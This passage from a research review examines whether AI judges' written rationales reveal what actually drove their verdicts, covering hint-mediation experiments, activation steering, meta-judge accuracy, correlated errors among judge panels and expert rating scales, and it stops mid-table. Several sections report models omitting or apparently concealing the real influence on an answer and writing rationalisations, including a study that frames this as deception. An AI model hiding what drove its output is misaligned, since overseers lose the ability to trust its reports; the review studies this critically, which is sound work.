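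Their most interesting evidence separates two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. It can do so directly, or it can change the reasoning, which then changes the answer. Let $p(x, c)$ be the probability of the hinted answer given question $x$ and chain of thought $c$, and let $x_h$ and $c_h$ be the question with the hint and the reasoning that the model wrote after seeing it. The direct and indirect effects are

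$$\text{NDE} = \mathbb{E}[p(x_h, c) - p(x, c)]$$

$$\text{NIE} = \mathbb{E}[p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)]$$

To measure the indirect effect, the researchers remove the hint from the question but keep the reasoning it produced. Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 without any hint. If adding the hint to the question but keeping the reasoning written without it raises this to 0.35, the direct effect is 0.25. If leaving the hint out of the question but using the reasoning written with it raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.40, the indirect effect is 0.30.

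With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was positive for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor. The reasoning therefore helped produce the answer. The direct effect was generally larger than the indirect effect when the answer appeared in the prompt's metadata, but generally smaller when black squares marked the right option in the worked examples.

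Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many chains of thought for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ would mention the hint. For Gemma 3 4B and the professor's hint, this reached almost 90% with 16 attempts. They take this as a sign that the model can report the hint but often leaves it out. However, if each attempt had just a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 attempts would give $1 - 0.87^{16} \approx 0.89$. Someone who relies on a judge normally sees one rationale, not sixteen. And for the other two kinds of hint, extra attempts made little difference in the small models. (The model that looked for mentions was itself unreliable, although a stricter word search didn't change the results of their other tests.)

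The mediation result is convincing, but it doesn't establish that a reader can learn from the text what drove the answer. A hint could lead a model to write a slanted argument for the hinted answer, and that argument could then make the answer more likely. The argument would be a real cause of the answer, but it would still be rationalising a choice that the hint had prompted.

Mediation doesn't excuse the judges in the two studies by Marioriyad and colleagues either. The judges gave their verdicts before their rationales, so the label couldn't have influenced the verdicts through the rationales. The rationales may just be incomplete, since the prompt asked only for a brief reason, but that is a weak excuse for Claude 3 Haiku, whose rationales omitted what was often the deciding factor.

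Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested whether models would report an influence when asked about it directly. They asked three reasoning models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and inserted a sentence into the model's private reasoning that told it to leave out an obvious choice, such as Einstein. One version gave a plausible reason, that pseudoscientific groups had misused his name, and an extreme version gave hatred of humans as the reason. They then asked the model why Einstein wasn't on the list.

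| Model | Obvious choice still listed, extreme reason | Inserted reason disclosed, extreme | Obvious choice still listed, plausible reason | Inserted reason disclosed, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 5.1% | 43.6% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 17.9% | 7.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 1.0% | 13.9% | 14.2% |

Without an insertion, the models listed the obvious choice over 99% of the time. When they didn't disclose the inserted reason for omitting it, they typically gave another, such as a wish to cover a range of fields. Lack of space can't explain the nondisclosure, because the question was only about the missing choice. All three models were much less likely to disclose the embarrassing reason than the respectable one. Hao and colleagues call this concealment, and report strong activity in internal directions associated with sycophancy and deception.

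Other explanations are possible. The models hadn't written the inserted sentence and may have treated it as an aberration rather than their own reason. The paper also describes asking the follow-up question for all 30,000 answers. If so, DeepSeek-R1 often had to explain the absence of something that was on its list, which would lower its disclosure rate. Activity in a "deception" direction suggests an intention to deceive but doesn't establish one.

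For someone auditing a judge, it may not matter much whether an omission is concealment or compression. If a label changes the verdict and the rationale omits it, the auditor can't use the rationale to find that bias in either case. But the omission doesn't show that the reasons the judge did give played no part in the verdict.

### Does the judgment come before the reasoning?

Having a judge model write its rationale before its verdict won't make the rationale faithful if the verdict is already determined before the model writes anything. Researchers can look for signs of such an early verdict in the model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output.

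Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, asked Qwen2.5-14B whether it supported or opposed statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option." They found the direction along which its activations varied most. In one of the middle layers, the activations' position along this direction correlated strongly with the model's answer ($r = 0.89$). The direction also almost perfectly matched one for judging whether simple claims about the alphabet were true. The model seems to use much the same internal scale to judge whether something is good and whether it is true.

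They then pushed the activations along this direction while the model reasoned and answered:

$$h \leftarrow h + aV$$

where $h$ is the activations at the chosen layer, $V$ is the direction and $a$ is the strength of the push. The model had to write its reasoning before its answer. When the push favoured a false answer, the reasoning often changed to support it. To defend the claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet, the model wrote that "i" comes before "h". On a question about toads and frogs, a push towards "no" made it focus on their differences, and a push towards "yes" made it cite their shared classification. Pushes like these increased coherent but false arguments in all eight models that Lu and colleagues tested.

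This is direct evidence that an internal leaning can shape a rationale even when the rationale comes first. It is weaker evidence that this normally happens, because the researchers induced the leaning and kept applying it while the model wrote. The tasks also used questions and statements rather than comparisons of two responses. Sometimes the model reasoned correctly but still gave the wrong answer, a mismatch that a consistency check would catch.

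*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) addresses part of this gap by reading a model's activations before it writes any reasoning. A linear classifier could already predict the final answer from them. Pushing the activations towards the other answer could change the model's answer, and the reasoning then sometimes contained invented premises or reached a conclusion that didn't follow. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) recounts a related result by Mirtaheri and Belkin, who used classifiers to predict whether a model would use a hint. Classifiers that read the activations before the first word of reasoning did as well as a language model that had read the whole chain of thought, and classifiers that read them after the reasoning did better.

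*Opening LLM Judges* (2026) found that classifiers trained on judges' activations often picked the better response more reliably than the judges' own verdicts did. On RewardBench 2, the classifiers were 84% accurate and the verdicts 62%, but on JudgeBench the figures were only 54% and 52%. A judge's activations can therefore contain information about quality that its verdict doesn't reflect. That information isn't quite the same as a hidden verdict, because the classifier may have learned what the benchmark's annotators prefer.

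When a judge model writes its reasoning before its verdict, the reasoning may still determine the verdict. Xu tried to find out whether a fact-checking judge had considered the verdict "conflicting" by looking at the probabilities of the possible verdict words. This didn't work because the judge had already stated its verdict in the written reasoning, and the verdict word only repeated it. An internal leaning could have shaped the reasoning beforehand, but any evidence that the judge had considered another verdict would have to come from before the verdict word.

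How much a judge's verdict depends on its written reasoning probably varies with the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises earlier work in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to get the answer, while on other questions the model kept writing long after it had settled on an answer. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) argues that the decisive computation often happens internally before it appears in the text, but says this conclusion is open to revision and depends on the task. A judge that has to check a long calculation may therefore rely on its written steps more than a judge that compares the style of two stories.

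A correct verdict is little evidence that the rationale reveals what drove it. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent relationship between how unfaithful a chain of thought was and whether the answer was right. Chains of thought tended to be less faithful when the model was uncertain of its answer, so the best place to plant cues may be in close decisions.

### Do judges decide better when they write reasons?

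Even an unfaithful rationale might be useful if writing it improved the verdict. The evidence on accuracy is mixed, and neither the comparison of twelve judges in *PRIMEAPE* nor the study of code reviewers found that asking for reasons reliably helps. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* measured consistency instead, using SAGE, a test with 650 questions and six answers to each. The judge compares every pair of answers in both orders. In the easy version, the answers come from six models of very different ability. In the hard version, they all come from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

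The researchers ran thirteen judges both with an explanation before each verdict and with the verdict alone. The table shows the share of pairs on which some of these judges gave inconsistent verdicts when the two answers swapped places, so lower is better.

| Judge | Easy, with reasons | Easy, without | Hard, with reasons | Hard, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 8.2% | 25.0% | 24.4% |
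| GPT-5 Chat | 14.3% | 15.2% | 43.6% | 44.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.7% | 12.9% | 46.7% | 34.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.4% | 15.2% | 50.2% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 16.2% | 18.0% | 41.3% | 64.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 13.3% | 19.1% | 41.5% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 36.4% | 57.3% | 62.5% |

On the easy pairs, ten of the thirteen judges were less consistent without reasons. On the hard pairs, seven were less consistent and six were slightly or substantially more consistent. The paper suggests that weaker models need to write reasons and the strongest don't. This fits Qwen3-30B and Llama, but not GPT-4o mini, which was among the least consistent judges on the hard pairs and improved considerably without reasons. The comparison also isn't the same for every model, because Gemini 2.5 Pro reasons privately before it answers, and removing its visible explanation doesn't remove that reasoning.

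A judge can also be consistent without being accurate. For example, one that always picks the longer answer will never contradict itself, even when the longer answer is worse. Across the thirteen judges, those that were less consistent on SAGE tended to make more errors on RewardBench 2, with a rank correlation of 0.89. But this correlation compares different models, and a prompt change that makes one model more consistent may not make it more accurate.

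The content of what a judge writes before its verdict may matter more than whether it writes anything. When the researchers had judges write one set of criteria for each question and apply it to every pair of answers, self-contradictions on the hard pairs fell by 16.1%. They attribute the drop to judges no longer changing their standards between pairs.

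## Where automated meta-judges go wrong

Many of the checks described so far rely on meta-judges, which also make mistakes. Some of these mistakes are hard to see in the figures researchers usually report.

### What goes into a meta-judge

A judge receives a prompt and one or more answers. According to the survey by Silva and colleagues, a meta-judge receives all of this plus the judge's evaluation. It may score the evaluation, pick the best of several or combine them into a new one. The meta-judge can be one model or a panel, and its instructions can be a single sentence or a long rubric. In one training method, the same model answers questions, judges its answers and compares those judgments to produce data for further training.

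Meta-judges are popular mainly because they are cheaper and faster than people. Human labels also contain errors, and agreement with them is a poor target on questions too hard for the annotators.

Li, Mohamud and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs as Meta-Judges*, built a fairly typical system. People drafted a basic rubric, and GPT-4 expanded it into seven criteria, each scored from 1 to 5. The overall score is

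$$S = \sum_j w_j s_j$$

where $s_j$ is the score on criterion $j$ and $w_j$ its weight. Accuracy and logical soundness have weights of 0.2 each, and the other five criteria, such as clarity and fairness, share the remaining 0.6. The system keeps judgments that score above 4.5 and discards the rest. This lets some doubtful judgments through, since one that gets 3 for accuracy and 5 for everything else scores 4.6.

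The system was tested on 350 judgments by GPT-4o mini, each about a pair of answers in which one was objectively correct. The panels consisted of GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Filter | Share of kept judgments with the right verdict |
|---|---|
| None | 61.7% |
| One model, short prompt | 68.9% |
| Two models, discussion | 72.6% |
| Two models, average score | 75.6% |
| Two models, majority vote | 77.3% |

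With only two models, a majority means both, so the "majority vote" keeps a judgment only if each model scores it above 4.5. Much of its advantage may come from this strictness. Li and colleagues don't report how many right judgments the vote discarded, but the percentages give some indication. Of the 154 judgments on knowledge questions, 96 were right. The published 79.07% is possible only if the vote kept 43 or 86 of the 154, so it discarded at least 28 of the right ones. That may be acceptable for someone collecting clean training data, but not for someone measuring how often a judge is right.

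The test also counts a kept judgment as a success whenever its verdict is right, regardless of the reasons given. So it doesn't show that the scores for logic or clarity reflect the quality of the rationale.

### Precision, recall and a misleading 80%

Precision and recall, which earlier measured the overlap between two lists of reasons, can also measure how well a meta-judge finds the rationales with some property, such as admitting the influence of a planted cue. Precision is then the share of flagged rationales that really have the property, and recall is the share of rationales with the property that the meta-judge flags:

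$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of correct flags, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of misses. If the property is rare, a meta-judge can do badly on both and still be right most of the time.

The study of planted hints by Zaman and Srivastava is a good example. They used GPT-OSS-20B to decide whether a chain of thought said that the hint had influenced the answer, and labelled 100 cases by hand to test it. The detector had an accuracy of 80%, a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. These counts are reconstructed from the published rates:

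| | By hand: credits the hint | By hand: doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Detector: credits the hint | 5 | 9 |
| Detector: doesn't | 11 | 75 |

A program that always answered "no" would be right in 84 cases, four more than the detector.

The detector flagged 14 chains of thought as acknowledging that the model followed the hint, and hand labelling found 16. Because the detector's misses and false alarms nearly cancel out, its estimate of how often models omit the hint (86%) is close to the hand-labelled figure (84%). But most of the chains of thought it flagged were false alarms, so it is a poor way to find the ones that do acknowledge following the hint.

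The false alarms matter more when a study gives the model many attempts. By this detector's count, Gemma 3 4B had an almost 90% chance of mentioning the professor's hint at least once in 16 attempts. In the hand-labelled sample, the detector wrongly flagged 9 of 84 chains of thought, or 11%. If false alarms occurred independently at that rate, 16 attempts would produce at least one about 84% of the time, even if the model never credited the hint. False alarms are unlikely to explain the whole result, because they are probably not independent on the same question, and extra attempts made little difference for the other kinds of hint. Still, I would want the result repeated with a better detector before relying on it.

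GPT-4o did better on the same 100 cases, with 87% accuracy and 80% precision, because it raised fewer false alarms. But it missed 12 of the 16 chains of thought that credited the hint, one more than the cheaper model.

The rationale grader in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, by a different Li and colleagues, looks much better. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether rationales for correct verdicts identified the error planted in the losing answer, and it accepted 622 of 700. An annotator reviewed all 78 rejections and 42 of the acceptances, and agreed with the grader on 110 of the 120. In the other ten cases, six of which concerned omissions, the grader had rejected a rationale that the annotator thought good enough.

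The grader had a precision of 87% (68 of 78) at finding bad rationales, but its recall is much less certain. The annotator found no bad rationales among the 42 acceptances checked, but with so small a sample, the true share could be as high as 7%. The grader would then have missed over 40 bad rationales among its 622 acceptances, and its recall would be only about 61%. The annotator also saw the grader's labels, which probably raised agreement between the two. Li and colleagues treat their scores as a lower bound on rationale quality, but 42 cases are too few to support that claim.

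Scoring rationales only when the verdict is correct makes a big difference to a weak judge's results. On a subset of hard pairs, 75% of GPT-4o mini's rationales for correct verdicts passed, but it gave both a correct verdict and a good rationale on only about 20% of all the pairs. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two figures were 86% and 77%.

### Different graders, different results

Some disagreements between graders come from different ideas of what to count. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, collected 10,276 chains of thought from 12 models that had switched to a wrong answer because of a hint. Three classifiers then decided whether each chain of thought acknowledged the hint:

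- A list of 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", found an acknowledgment in 74.4%.
- The same patterns, followed by a vote of three language models on the cases that the patterns missed, found one in 82.6%.
- Claude Sonnet 4, which had to decide whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, found one in 69.7%.

(The first figure is doubtful, because Young's breakdown by type of hint implies about 82% for the patterns alone.)

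The gap was widest for hints that gave someone's opinion. The patterns-plus-vote method counted 97.3% of these chains of thought as acknowledging the hint, while Sonnet counted 53.9%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.06. In 883 cases only the patterns-plus-vote method found an acknowledgment, and in two cases only Sonnet did.

In many of these disagreements, a model writes that a professor suggested B, then that its own analysis also leads to B. The patterns detect a mention, but Sonnet's verdict is no, because the text presents the analysis as the reason. Young considers both readings defensible. Sonnet's seems better to me for assessing process faithfulness, because the model had changed its answer to B after seeing the hint, so a claim to have reached B independently is probably misleading.

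Two classifiers can also produce similar overall rates while disagreeing on many individual cases. For hints about how a grader would mark the answer, their rates were 80.6% and 77.7%, but they disagreed on 543 of 2,829 cases.

The choice of classifier also changed how the models ranked. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the twelve by patterns plus vote but seventh by Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B went from ninth to third. Nobody labelled these cases by hand, so the study can't show which classifier is most accurate. Young recommends running at least two classifiers and publishing their full prompts. This can be cheap, as Sonnet's labels for the whole set cost about $49.

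### Noticing an error and finding it

A meta-judge may correctly detect that a rationale contains an error but identify the wrong sentence. To measure this, Mittal and Arike took 450 mathematical solutions in which people had approved every step. They had a language model rewrite one step in the middle of each solution so that it looked plausible but no longer followed from the earlier steps.

In the first task, the judge received one step and everything before it, and decided whether the step followed. In the second, it received the whole solution and had to identify the faulty step, if there was one. The researchers also ran both tasks on the original solutions to count false alarms.

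| | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step: caught the bad step | 82.7% | 94.7% | 92.0% |
| One step: false alarms | 11.4% | 29.6% | 10.4% |
| Whole solution: reported an error | 89.3% | 88.4% | 94.2% |
| Whole solution: named the right step | 57.6% | 55.8% | 68.0% |
| Whole solution: false alarms | 54.9% | 49.3% | 40.4% |

DeepSeek caught the most bad steps in the first task, but it also rejected almost 30% of the good ones. When judging whole solutions, all three models reported errors in 40% to 55% of the intact ones. The human labellers may have missed a few real flaws, but surely not enough to explain rates this high.

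How much this matters depends on how common errors are. If half of all solutions were faulty, 70% of o4-mini's alarms would be right. If one in ten were faulty, only about 21% would be right, so someone checking them would spend most of their time on sound arguments.

When the models did report an error in a faulty solution, the step they named was within two steps of the actual error 76% to 81% of the time, and it tended to be too early. These reports may still be useful to a person who reads the surrounding steps, but a training method that penalises the named step would often penalise a good one.

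The bad steps that o4-mini caught contained more mathematical symbols than those it missed. Most judge rationales are ordinary prose, so o4-mini may catch a smaller share of the bad steps in them than these detection rates suggest.

Missing steps were harder for the meta-judges to detect. Mittal and Arike deleted between 10% and 70% of the middle steps and asked the models to score completeness from 0 to 4. Even with 70% gone, the average scores were 2.95 for GPT-4.1, 3.29 for DeepSeek and 2.91 for o4-mini, compared with a reference average of 2.17.

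Those reference scores also came from GPT-4.1, which this time was given the original solution and a list of the deleted steps. No person checked the scores, which is a weakness. With the same rubric, GPT-4.1 graded considerably more harshly when it had this extra information.

### Why a panel adds less than its size suggests

Taking a vote among several meta-judges, rather than relying on one, works well when their errors are independent. But language models are trained on overlapping data with similar methods, and they often make the same mistakes.

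One way to express the loss is the effective number of judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar{\rho}}$$

where $n$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\rho}$ is the average correlation between their errors. With no correlation, ten judges count as ten. With perfect correlation, they count as one. As the panel grows, the effective number approaches $1/\bar{\rho}$, so a correlation of 0.4 caps it at 2.5 however many judges there are.

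*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how correlated judges' errors are, using pairs of responses with known labels. Ten judges, made from five small open-weight models with two prompts each, had an average error correlation of 0.21, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. These three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

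The consequences for meta-judging are easy to work out. Suppose two models each err on a share $p$ of cases, with correlation $\rho$. When the first is wrong, the second is wrong too with probability

$$p + \rho(1 - p)$$

A model that is right 92% of the time can still be a poor check on another if their errors are correlated. If both models have an error rate of $p = 0.08$ and the correlation between their errors is $\rho = 0.56$, the second model, judging the same cases afresh, would repeat about 60% of the first one's mistakes, compared with 8% if their errors were independent.

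Choosing models from different companies hardly reduced the correlation between their errors, which was 0.42 for strong models from different providers and 0.40 for Gemini models. The errors of strong and weak models were nearly unrelated (0.07), but a mixed panel of eleven voted correctly less often than the three strong models alone (91.5% versus 93.3%). Hossain and colleagues caution that the effective number measures how much information the votes carry and doesn't predict the majority's accuracy.

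Treating ten votes on each of 100 pairs as 1,000 independent observations also makes small differences between systems look more certain than they are. In up to 28% of the researchers' comparisons, this produced a statistically significant result that disappeared when they counted each pair once.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found even fewer effective votes on natural language inference. On the main dataset, nine models from seven families were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. The best single model scored 71.8%, and on two other datasets the best model beat the panel. All nine models gave the same label on 319 of 1,000 items, and 29 of those labels were wrong.

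"Wrong" here means differing from the majority of 100 human annotators, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some shared errors may be reasonable minority readings. That explanation is less plausible for *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where the questions had an answer key. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

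Using better models does not necessarily solve this problem either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong.

However, Mittal and Arike found that their three judges mostly missed different bad steps, and estimate that the three together could catch over 98% of such steps. But reaching that figure presumably means flagging a step whenever any one judge does, which would also combine their false alarms.

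### Favouring related models

A meta-judge may also prefer text written by itself or related models. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Removing the rubric didn't weaken the effect. Revealing which model wrote each answer slightly reduced it, so hiding the names is not much of a safeguard.

The evidence that judges favour models from their own family is weaker. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports that nine of twelve scores that Qwen-based models gave one another were favourable. If favourable and unfavourable scores were equally likely, nine or more of the twelve would be favourable about 7% of the time. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites several other studies that found that judges prefer models that belong to the same family or behave similarly.

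These studies concern answers, and a preference for related models' rationales could work differently. Li and colleagues tested for such a preference in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, where a Claude model graded other Claude models. On 26 Claude rationales, the Claude grader accepted 50%, GPT-4o accepted 69% and the human annotator accepted 73%. If anything, the Claude grader was too strict with related models' rationales. The sample is small, but it suggests that the direction of the bias is worth measuring in each case. Gemini's triple role in R-Align is harder to defend without such a check.

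### The regress, and when matching is easier

A meta-judge without the evidence and the relevant expertise can check only the form of a rationale. In the clinical example, the rationale that missed the recorded allergy is clear, specific and consistent with its verdict, so the meta-judge would probably rate it highly.

The meta-judge usually explains its grade too, so the same questions apply to its own explanation. When o4-mini wrongly accepted a bad step in Mittal and Arike's test, its explanations tended to include phrases like "directly follows" or "a valid next step", which don't help a reader tell whether the grade was right. A third model could check the meta-judge, but its output would then need checking too. Silva and colleagues conclude that stacking models has limited value, because the models share biases and mostly check internal consistency rather than truth.

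The best reply is that grading can be easier than judging. A meta-judge doesn't need to find the error in a clinical summary if someone tells it that the duration is wrong and asks only whether the rationale mentions it. The regress then ends with whoever knew about the error. There is good evidence for this reply. Human reasons made graders much more accurate in the RM-NLHF experiment, and GPT-4.1 scored incomplete solutions more strictly when it had a list of the missing steps. The grader in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* was also told which error to look for, but on benchmarks without planted errors it had to decide what counted as a substantive reason. Li and colleagues didn't validate that version against human judgments and left its scores out of their main results.

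But matching isn't always easy. The hint detector was given the exact hint to look for and still missed 11 of 16 cases. It had to judge whether the text attributed the answer to the hint, which takes more interpretation than finding a mention. The right-reason scorer in the study of outdated documents also often disagreed with a person applying the same written rule. Entailment between two short texts can be difficult too, as the results from Kohli's nine models show.

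Using a meta-judge to check rationales against an answer key works best when the point to match is specific, the rationale either states it or doesn't, and the key is right. It works less well for omissions, comparisons of overall quality, and good reasons that the key leaves out. There is usually no key for process faithfulness, although a planted cue supplies part of one because the researcher knows what changed. Otherwise, someone with the evidence and relevant expertise has to make the key or read the rationales directly.

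## Designing an expert rating scale for hallucinated rationales

Experts need to know exactly what to look for in a judge's rationale. If they are asked only to rate its quality from 1 to 5, one physician may deduct a point for a false claim and another for clumsy wording, and both will enter a 4. Most published scales that try to avoid this problem are for clinical summaries, legal answers or forecasts, but their design choices also suit judges' rationales quite well.

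### Rating whole rationales, steps or claims

The quickest method is to rate the text as a whole. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) introduced PDSQI-9, a scale for physicians to rate summaries that language models write from a patient's notes. Physicians give the whole summary one rating on each of nine items, such as accuracy, thoroughness and organisation. Even so, junior physicians took a median of eleven minutes per summary, including the time to read about 3,000 words of notes.

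A rating of a whole text doesn't show which claim in it was false. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada, 2026) therefore assesses both whole answers and individual mentions of statutes and precedents. GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus wrote 189 answers to the exam's essay questions. Seven law-faculty experts, one per subject, graded each answer as a whole out of 100, considering how well it identified the issues, analysed the law, applied it to the facts and presented the argument. Separately, a law graduate found all 3,016 mentions of statutes and precedents and labelled each as a hallucination or not. A mention was a hallucination if its name or number didn't match a real law or precedent, or if its quotation contradicted the original. Hallucinations made up 15% of the mentions of laws and 67% of the mentions of precedents,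 a difference that the grades out of 100 could not have shown.

For a proof or a chain of legal inferences, the step may be a better unit to rate than the claim, because every claim can be true even when the conclusion doesn't follow.

Rating every claim takes time, and many claims hardly matter. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, propose that raters of legal answers label only consequential claims, meaning those whose truth or falsity could plausibly change what the user does or how the user sees the risk. A filing deadline is consequential, but a remark that deadlines vary usually isn't. Even with this restriction, they estimate that drafting the claims and linking them to sources takes 10 to 20 minutes per question, and that legal review of a difficult question takes another 20 to 40 minutes.

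Every rater should probably label all the claims in a judge's rationale, working from a list that one person has prepared beforehand. Most rationales are short, so this is manageable. If raters labelled only the claims that bear on the verdict, they would disagree about which claims those are and end up labelling different lists.

### Separate ratings for separate faults

A total score can hide a serious fault. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* scored notes from seven software products on ten attributes, each from 1 to 5, and added up the scores. Five products had a median total of at least 45.5 out of 50. A note with the lowest score for accuracy and full marks for everything else would get 46. The paper also reports the scores for each attribute, but a buyer who compares only the totals would miss the low accuracy score.

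In the Japanese study, two ratings of the same answers favored different models, so someone choosing between the models needs both. Without example answers or statutes in the prompt, o3 averaged 29.8 out of 100 for its legal reasoning and GPT-4o averaged 16.2. But 35% of o3's mentions of laws and precedents were hallucinations, compared with 12% of GPT-4o's. Because o3 also cited far more, its 21 answers contained 236 hallucinated mentions, while GPT-4o's contained only 12.

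In *ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), five clinicians rated models' explanations of clinical predictions on three scales from 1 to 5. When models used discharge summaries to predict whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days, their explanations averaged 3.93 for reasoning and completeness but only 2.80 for clinical accuracy and safety.

Statistical evidence also supports rating accuracy separately. A factor analysis, which looks for groups of scores that rise and fall together, found four groups in the PDSQI-9 ratings. Accuracy was almost alone in its group, while organisation, succinctness and citation shared another. This may be partly because of how the researchers made the summaries. They gave the models a random mix of good and bad instructions, telling them to introduce errors in some summaries, so accuracy may have varied more independently than in ordinary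 use.

In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) divided reasoning more finely, using five rating scales. Their benchmark, Prophet Arena, has language models estimate the probabilities of future events from news sources and market prices. A judge model and human raters both graded the models' reasoning on these scales.

| Scale | Highest score (5) | Lowest score (1) |
|---|---|---|
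| Sources used | Every fact has a direct, authoritative source | No meaningful citations, or only unreliable or fabricated ones |
| Evidence extracted | All the critical evidence, correctly ranked by importance | Only superficial or irrelevant facts |
| Combination and weighting | Step-by-step reasoning with explicit numerical weights | A list of facts with nothing connecting them |
| Uncertainties and counterpoints | Several specific uncertainties, with their effect on the probabilities | No meaningful recognition of uncertainty |
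| Mapping to final probabilities | Every probability is "mathematically derivable" from the evidence and weights | Arbitrary numbers with no connection to the analysis |

Rating evidence separately from mapping is useful because a model can find the right facts and still give a number that doesn't follow from them. The judge model gave Llama 4 Maverick an average of 3.29 for evidence and 2.14 for mapping. But a high mapping score shows only that a reader can get from the reasons to the number, not that the model reached it that way. When Yang and colleagues prompted models to set out their reasoning more fully, forecast accuracy hardly changed, and they suggest that the extra text was mainly a structured summary.

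The main gap in these scales is that none measures only whether the facts are true to the sources. A rationale could lose marks for its use of sources because it misreports an article or because its links are broken, so a scale for hallucinated rationales needs a separate item for false claims. *Navigating the ethical landscape of scholarly publishing* is a good example to follow. Raters in that study compared each model's conclusion about an authorship dispute with an expert committee's, then went through a separate checklist of hallucinations, which covered invented policies, allegations, people and references, with space for anything else.

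### Describing every level in words

A physician who sees only "1 = poor, 5 = excellent" has to decide what a 3 means. PDSQI-9 has a description, or anchor, for every level. These are the anchors for accuracy, slightly shortened:

| Score | Anchor |
|---|---|
| 5 | All assertions can be traced back to the notes |
| 4 | At least one assertion doesn't match the source or its timing, but the diagnosis, treatment and so on are still right |
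| 3 | At least one assertion comes from a note but appears in the wrong context, such as an incorrectly specific diagnosis |
| 2 | A major error, with an overt falsification or fabrication |
| 1 | Multiple major errors, with overt falsifications or fabrications |

The instructions define fabrication as making up information and falsification as distorting information that was in the notes. If a summary repeats something clinically implausible that a physician wrote in the notes, it counts as neither, which settles a case raters would otherwise argue about. The same rule makes sense for a judge's rationale, since a claim is grounded if it matches the evidence, even if the evidence is wrong.

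PDSQI-9 also distinguishes two kinds of omission. An omission is pertinent if the missing detail would prompt the reader to act, and potentially pertinent if it would merely be useful to know. For example, a family doctor has to act on a consultant's recommendation to order a bone-density scan, but not on a note that the consultant has already ordered one.

Even careful anchors can leave gaps. On PDSQI-9, a summary gets 3 for thoroughness if its only fault is one pertinent omission, and 2 if it also has multiple potentially pertinent omissions. It isn't clear what a summary with one pertinent and one potentially pertinent omission should get. Trying the anchors on a few awkward cases should reveal most such gaps. Three senior physicians tested PDSQI-9, and its wording was revised until all three agreed on it.

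Anchors such as "leaves out an important point" also depend on knowing which points are important. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly easy way to settle this in advance. The researchers worked with ten experts in medicine, astrophysics and psychology on seven tasks, such as predicting sepsis. A language model searched the literature and drafted a list of criteria for each task. The experts then removed wrong or irrelevant criteria, added missing ones and revised the list until it reflected their consensus. One criterion for sepsis is that age over 65 increases the risk of rapid progression and death.

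A model labels the match between an explanation's claims and each criterion as complete, partial or none. Citing the patient's age of 72 as a reason for high risk would be a complete match, as would citing an age of 37 as a reason for low risk. Citing an age of 64 as a reason for high risk might be only a partial match, because 64 is below the experts' threshold. Human raters could use the same lists of criteria to look for material omissions in a judge's rationale, although a fixed list won't include the unusual detail that settles a particular case.

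### When a real source doesn't support the claim

Claims also need clear labels, and "supported" is the hardest to define. Taranukhin and Shwartz argue that the usual definition of a legal hallucination as a made-up case is too narrow. In their main example, someone has lost a federal civil case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A model answers yes and cites Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure. The answer is wrong because Rule 4(a)(1)(B) gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party, but the cited rule exists, is current and does give 30 days in ordinary civil cases.

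The citation would pass the hallucination check in the Japanese study, because the rule is real and the answer reports its content correctly. The mistake is applying the rule to this case. Taranukhin and Shwartz say the source must give warrant for the claim, meaning it must support this specific claim for this jurisdiction, date and situation. They propose seven labels, and the last column below matches each to the simpler labels in the illustrative scale later in this section.

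| Legal label | Meaning | Simpler label |
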